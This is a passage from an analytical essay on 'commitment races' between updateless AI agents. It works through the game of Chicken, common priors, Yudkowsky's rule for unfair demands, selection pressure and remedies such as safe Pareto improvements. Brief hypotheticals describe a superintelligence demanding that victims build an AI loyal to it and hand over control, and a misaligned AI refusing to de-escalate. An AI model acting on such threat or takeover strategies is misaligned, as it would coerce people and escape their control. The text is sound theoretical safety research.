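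Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, examines a closely related mistake, in which each driver chooses as if she moves first and the other watches and responds. He observes that if both think this way, they die in a head-on crash. He traces the mistake to an ambiguity in "if I drive straight, he will expect me to". A driver who is convinced that both are rational, and that her opponent can work out what rational drivers do, may accept this as a statement about what is likely. She can't conclude that if she *were* to drive straight, he would have expected it, because she hasn't yet worked out whether driving straight is rational.

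He draws a comparison with someone who is good at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect only by marking the correct total on a test. She can reasonably believe that if she will conclude the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be foolish to mark $130 because she believes this and would prefer $130 to $125.

When Alice faced a predictor, her policy determined what he did. But if she and Bob both dare whatever the other does, neither will give way. Their choices could still be related if they reason alike. Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two agents who knew each other to be perfectly rational would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same doubt about commitment races.

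Only a small chance of such similarity is needed to deter Alice. Suppose she gives a probability *m* to Bob's choice matching hers, whatever it is, and is certain that he will otherwise swerve. Daring is then worth −10 × *m* and swerving is worth −0.5, so she dares only if *m* is below 5%. If her probability that he otherwise swerves is 0.97, the limit falls to about 2.2%. (This assumes that she counts the match as a reason to swerve, as an updateless agent would but a causal decision theorist would not.)

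DiGiovanni doubts that agents would reason similarly enough. Two agents can share a decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. He adds that no bargaining method is best in general, because what works depends on whom an agent bargains with. This gives Alice good reason not to count on Bob making the same choice as her, but daring would make sense only if she were more than 95% sure that he wouldn't. The calculation is less helpful if one is stronger or has more to lose, because it may then be unclear what making the "same" choice would mean.

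### Common priors and shared evidence

Economists who model agents with different information usually assume a *common prior*, meaning that the agents would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had no private information. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two agents with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event, even after receiving different evidence about it, if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

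Alice and Bob each use 0.97 for a probability about the other, so the matching numbers don't show that they have a common prior. Under a common prior, both would assign the same probability to Bob's swerving. Bob will certainly dare, so he could share a prior that gives his swerving 97% only if he were badly mistaken about himself.

Agents who share a prior can still crash, but not while both are confident that they won't. For example, suppose each swerves with probability 18/19 and both know it. They crash once in 361 games on average, as both expect, and each averages about −0.53. They could do slightly better by letting a coin decide who dares. Once they see the coin, neither gains by deviating, so they never crash and each averages −0.5.

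The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that agents can be rational without having a common prior. For agents that update, the lack of one may not matter for long, since by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem their forecasts often converge as evidence accumulates. But suppose Alice and Bob watch the same thousand games and then read each other's programs. They now agree about everything, including that they are about to crash, but each will still dare if it chose its policy from a prior of 0.97 and allowed for no exceptions.

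### Reasons to expect a weaker race

Without a prior, updateless decision theory doesn't tell an agent to commit to daring. This undermines any prediction that agents will race to commit simply because they are updateless. But a particular agent might still race, since it must act from some prior even if none is correct, and it may just use its beliefs on the day it decides.

An agent that doesn't know its rivals' priors also takes a risk by daring. Compared with swerving, Alice gains only 0.5 by daring if Bob swerves, and loses 9 if he dares too. She therefore swerves if there is more than a 1 in 19 chance that Bob's prior leads him to dare. DiGiovanni similarly expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones.

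However, he doesn't think we can be confident that every AI will find the risk too great. An AI with unusual values might not mind conflict much. If a crash cost Alice 2 instead of 10, she would dare whenever she thought Bob more than two-thirds likely to swerve, so she could commit while still quite uncertain about his prior.

Kokotajlo's original argument also assumes agents that threaten whenever threatening pays and yield whenever yielding pays. He later argued that real agents won't start out this way unless someone designs them to, and that they will tend to abandon this reasoning once they understand where it leads. They will probably have learned or inherited some defences against exploitation. Threatening such agents wastes resources at best, and may provoke others to unite against the threatener.

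He suggests, for example, an agent that ordinarily maximises expected utility but refuses any plan that a classifier flags as letting another agent exploit it. DiGiovanni objects that this deters only rivals who respond to the refusal. A rival might have committed to its demand without considering how the agent would reply, and might have had good reason to do so given its own prior. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent can be impossible to exploit and still suffer greatly, since a rival may carry out a threat that benefits nobody.

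Dai is less hopeful that learning will protect AIs. He notes that people often give in to threats, even empty ones, and that an AI that learned from people might do the same. It might also face threats unlike any in human history. Kokotajlo replied that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligence might demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

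Some kinds of training may produce agents worth threatening. As long as the value-based learners described earlier kept meeting drivers who had dared, they could settle only on swerving. If Alice thinks most trained agents are like this, she has a reason to commit to daring. Learned agents therefore weaken the race only if their training taught them to resist threats and other agents expect them to resist.

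### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival who seems committed. He illustrates this with two players dividing $10. One demands an amount, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. He would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding $6 earns slightly less than $5 on average. The table extends his rule to larger demands.

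| Demand | Chance of agreeing | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5.00 | About $3.33 |
| $7 | Just under 71% | Just under $5.00 | About $2.14 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5.00 | About $0.56 |

Yudkowsky treats a large demand the same way whenever it arrives, so a rival gains nothing by committing to one before Yudkowsky has made any commitment. He also avoids all-out conflict with someone whose idea of fairness differs only slightly from his.

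But the rule removes the gain from bullying only when the victim follows it, and a bully has to choose its demand before knowing whether the victim does. Suppose agents that follow the rule accept a demand for $9 just often enough that it earns $4.90 on average. By demanding $9 instead of $5, the bully loses an average of 10 cents against each of these agents but gains $4 from any agent that accepts every demand. The larger demand is therefore worth making if the bully thinks more than about 2.4% of agents accept everything.

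A larger penalty would deter more bullies. If followers of the rule agreed to a $9 demand only four times in nine, the demand would earn $4 on average from them, and a bully would make it only if it thought that over 20% of agents accept everything. But a larger penalty also does more damage when agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Even under the mildest penalty, if Bob sincerely believes that he deserves $6, Alice will refuse him about one time in six, and both will get nothing.

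DiGiovanni says the rule would solve the whole problem only if nearly all agents followed it and had compatible standards of fairness, or if rivals chose their policies in response to Alice's. He sees no reason to be confident that either condition holds. Alice avoids making her policy depend on Bob's so he can't exploit her, and Bob may avoid making his depend on hers for the same reason.

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a similar rule for Chicken, in which Alice responds to Bob's commitment to dare by daring often enough that he regrets it. If she dares 5% of the time, he averages −0.5, no better than if both had swerved. This lowers her own average from −1 to −1.45. Soto asked why she would want to dare once she learned that Bob was daring. He added that Bob might also punish agents whose standard of fairness was too far from his own.

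### Reasons to expect a stronger race

If no prior is correct, Alice is free to adopt an optimistic one, which works as a commitment. Suppose she rewrites herself to act from a 99% prior that others will swerve, and to ignore any evidence against it. To a rival who can read her program, this has the same effect as throwing out her steering wheel. She could defend the prior as her honest opinion about how other agents behave, and observers would find this hard to disprove because they can't reliably infer an agent's prior from its behaviour.

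This gives her a new way to commit but doesn't by itself give her a new reason to do so. Before adopting the prior, she has to use her existing beliefs to judge whether it will serve her. If those beliefs give a 20% chance that Bob will dare whatever she does, daring has an expected loss of 2, and choosing an optimistic prior first doesn't change that. She gains from the prior only if she would also have gained from committing openly, or if others would punish an open commitment but tolerate an optimistic prior.

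Agents might also race over which prior everyone should use. One proposal is that all agents honour the commitments they would have made if they hadn't known who they were or what they valued, because they would then have rejected destructive races. Soto replied that this starting point might have several natural versions, each slightly better for some agents than for others. An agent that did best under one version might commit early to cooperating only on those terms, if it expected the rest to accept them. He also thinks that even an agent that didn't know who it was might favour some aggressive commitments, in case it turned out to be powerful and to have unusual values.

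Besides the gaps in awareness that worry Macé and colleagues, early commitment tends to leave an agent with a less accurate prior. Suppose 10% of drivers are committed to daring, which makes swerving the better policy. Each agent starts by treating every share as equally likely, watches some drivers, and then fixes its prior:

- If agents stop after 18 drivers, those that have seen no darers estimate the share at 5% and commit to daring. This happens to about 15% of them, so two agents that stop then will both dare in about 1 in 44 of their meetings.
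- If they stop after 100 drivers, only those that have seen four darers or fewer commit to daring. This happens to about 2.4% of them, and two such agents will both dare in about 1 in 1,800 of their meetings.

An agent that committed before seeing the eighteenth driver would always swerve, because it began with a pessimistic prior and had seen too little to overcome it. One that began with an optimistic prior might commit to daring before seeing anyone. Early commitment can therefore be cautious or aggressive, and it makes an agent's policy depend more on its starting prior, which nobody knows how to set.

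Some early commitments benefit everyone. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals depend on shared uncertainty, so the parties have to make them before they have had time to reflect seriously. For example, say Alice and Bob each have an even chance of winning 100 units of a resource, and each values 100 units at 10 and 50 units at about 7.1. If they agree beforehand to split the resource equally, each one's expected value rises from 5 to about 7.1. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to agree.

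This deal also depends on their priors. If Alice and Bob are each 75% confident of winning, each expects 7.5 without the deal, and neither will sign. The overconfidence that leads two agents to make clashing demands can also stop them from making an agreement that would help both.

### What ignorance alone implies

Arguments on both sides appeal to uncertainty about rivals' priors. To see what this uncertainty alone implies, suppose Alice knows that Bob dares only if he thinks the probability that she swerves is above some threshold *t*. She has no idea what probability he assigns, so she treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

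Bob swerves if his probability falls below *t*, and the chance of that is then *t*. Alice's probability that Bob swerves is therefore *t*, which leaves her indifferent between daring and swerving. With the usual payoffs, *t* is 18/19. If the payoff from a crash were only −2 for each of them, *t* would be 2/3. Alice would need less confidence to dare, but Bob would also be more likely to dare, so she would still be indifferent.

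So ignorance of Bob's prior neither deters Alice from daring nor encourages her to do it. With the usual payoffs, if she adds a 1% chance that Bob always swerves, her probability that he swerves rises from 94.74% to 94.79%, and she dares. If she instead adds a 1% chance that he always dares, it falls to 93.79%, and she swerves. (Her gain from daring in the first case is only 0.005, while her gain from swerving in the second is 0.09.)

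People who expect a weaker race assume that rivals dare more often than this kind of ignorance would imply, or that they resist threats. Those who expect a stronger race assume that agents will think their rivals likely to yield. The lack of a settled prior supports neither assumption, but it lets two agents make opposite assumptions about each other, or the same mistaken one, without violating any rule of updateless choice.

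The example also can't describe both agents accurately. If Bob reasons about Alice as she does about him, he assigns probability exactly *t* to her swerving, rather than an unknown number between 0 and 1, and both are indifferent. Gibbard calls an equilibrium neutral when each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's but not the only one, and he finds such equilibria strange. In Chicken, the neutral equilibrium requires each driver to swerve with probability 18/19, but a driver who expects this of the other has no reason to prefer that probability to any other.

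He suggests that neither player may need to randomise. It could be enough for each to be uncertain which type of opponent it faces, with the right probability for each type. Ordinary agents might learn those probabilities from experience, but updateless agents would have to start with them.

### Whether selection favours updateless agents

Selection might remove agents with bad priors even if evidence doesn't correct those priors. Soto suggests that selection could favour updateful agents, because an updateless agent bets heavily on its prior being right. He compares the updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected wealth, whereas a gambler who follows the Kelly rule limits each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

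Suppose each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake. A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row multiplies their wealth by about 6.2 on average, but has a 99.4% chance of losing it all. A Kelly gambler, who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, multiplies it by only about 1.5 on average but always has something left. In Soto's view, committing to daring is like staking everything, because it earns a lot if others give way and ends in disaster if they don't. An updateful agent can at least see that the other driver has dared and avoid the crash.

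Soto also gives the opposing argument, that updateful agents might lose most of their resources to rivals who exploit them. In Chicken, the two effects can balance. Imagine a population of agents that always dare and updateful agents that see this and swerve. When two updateful agents meet, both swerve. If *h* is the share of agents that always dare, the darers average −10 × *h*, while the updateful agents average −0.5 − 0.5 × *h*. The darers do better only when *h* is below 1/19. If more successful agents become more common, the share of darers will settle at about 5%.

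At that point two darers meet in 1 of every 361 games. If the penalty for a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, darers would settle at about 1 in 2,000, and two would meet in about one of every four million games. So selection could keep crashes rare without eliminating aggressive agents, provided agents met often enough for selection to work. It could not help with a single encounter that decides everything. DiGiovanni adds that AIs may become powerful enough to face very important negotiations before they are good at bargaining, and that selection among different rivals may have given them different methods.

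DiGiovanni also sees no clear selection pressure towards updateless agents. When agents can foresee a situation, updatelessness has no obvious advantage, because an agent with another decision theory could commit in advance to the policy that is best from that earlier standpoint. In a situation that neither kind of agent foresaw, an updateless agent could still cooperate without having made a specific commitment. But he argues that it would gain from this only if its choice was closely enough linked to its partner's, and a shared decision theory doesn't guarantee that.

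Soto is unsure which effect would dominate in the training of a single AI, among AIs on Earth, or between civilisations. He thinks a superintelligence's decision theory may depend largely on accidents of its training and history. He disputes that most superintelligences are very likely (above 80%) to converge on one well-defined degree of updatelessness or to coordinate easily without commitment races, and puts the probability below 50%. He also thinks it would be rather bad news if they adopted strong updateless commitments, because these would complicate their dealings with one another.

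### The claim of an easy solution

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that agents need not hurry to commit. An agent only has to decide before it simulates its rival closely enough to see the rival's commitment, so both have time to choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

If the demands still overlap, in the post each side punishes the other in proportion to its own shortfall. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each first destroys whatever the other has above 49%, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. These further punishments shrink at each step, and both agents end up with 47%.

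The extra punishment discourages Bob from gambling on a high demand. If Alice merely cut him back to 49%, he could demand 70% in case she asked for only 30%, and would lose nothing if he was wrong. Under the full rule, if both demand 50% plus some excess, each ends up with 50% minus three times that excess. Each therefore loses little if both demand 51%. If both demand 60%, as in DiGiovanni's example, each keeps only 20% and the other 60% of the pie is destroyed, and if both demand about 67%, neither gets anything.

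The rule works well when both agents have similar ideas of what the other will demand. The post's author expected superintelligences to allow for each other's biases and match their demands closely. Agents with unrelated priors have less basis for guessing each other's demands, and an updateless agent can't correct a bad guess after seeing the other's demand.

The author found two problems with the solution within days. On 13 April 2025, they noted that an agent deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it, but they still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, they described a possibly fatal flaw involving an agent that has made itself unable to negotiate, known in the discussion as a "rock with an ultimatum".

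The rule requires Alice to punish such an agent. But she could add an exception for any rival that became a rock without knowing about the exception. This would spare her some conflicts without encouraging anyone to become a rock, since it excludes rivals who did so because of it. If many agents add this exception, those that commit in ignorance of it will win, and the race may begin again. The author now thinks the rule may only keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

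A commenter defended the original conclusion differently, arguing that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become one, even if the rock can no longer respond. If unfair agents often disguised themselves as rocks, others would come to suspect and refuse every rock. The post's author thought this might be a better account than their own, but was still unsure that races would end fairly. Alice would also need a prior for how many rocks had once been agents that could foresee her refusal.

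Dai has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 and doubts that they have a good solution even in theory. He considers them a fundamental challenge to decision theory, rather than a problem that decision theorists have basically solved and that developers only need to get AIs to handle correctly. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that reasoning into a general theory. He finds it plausible that agents will just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or will mix racing with trade.

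Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he was describing properties a solution should have, which rule out some naive proposals, and wasn't claiming to have derived a solution. Kokotajlo accepts that perhaps no simple decision procedure performs well among many different agents, but he expects capable AIs to manage at least as well as people do. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to the arguments that treat this as nearly certain.

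### Remedies that don't require a shared prior

Agents that can't agree on a prior might still agree to limit the damage from a commitment race. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* proposes a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others have decided. The delay would create new races if used alone, so the proposal includes further measures to manage them.

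DiGiovanni favours *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose one AI will demand half the influence over a successor's values, while another will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. The two could keep these demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using any such device. Or they could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

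This approach suits agents with different priors because they don't need to agree on what is fair or how likely the other was to give way. In Chicken, Alice and Bob could each keep a policy of daring but fit their cars with bumpers that reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 3. If each put the probability of the other giving way at 0.97, they would still both dare and crash, but each would lose 3.

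But bumpers also make daring more attractive. If they reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 3, each driver will dare whenever it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to swerve, instead of about 95%. Two drivers who each think the other is 90% likely to swerve would both swerve without bumpers and get −0.5 each, but with bumpers they would crash and get −3 each. To prevent this, each driver has to choose its policy as if it would still lose 10 in a crash, and the other has to be able to verify that it chose this way. DiGiovanni lists such verification as an open research problem.

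Agents may also refuse an arrangement that would help them both. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down without a fight. Clippy expects that if it agrees to soften any conflict, Friendly will feel safe enough to demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused. Known results on when agents would accept safe Pareto improvements also assume that each agent has suitable beliefs about how agents who refuse will bargain. The agents therefore don't need a common prior, but some priors would still lead them to refuse.
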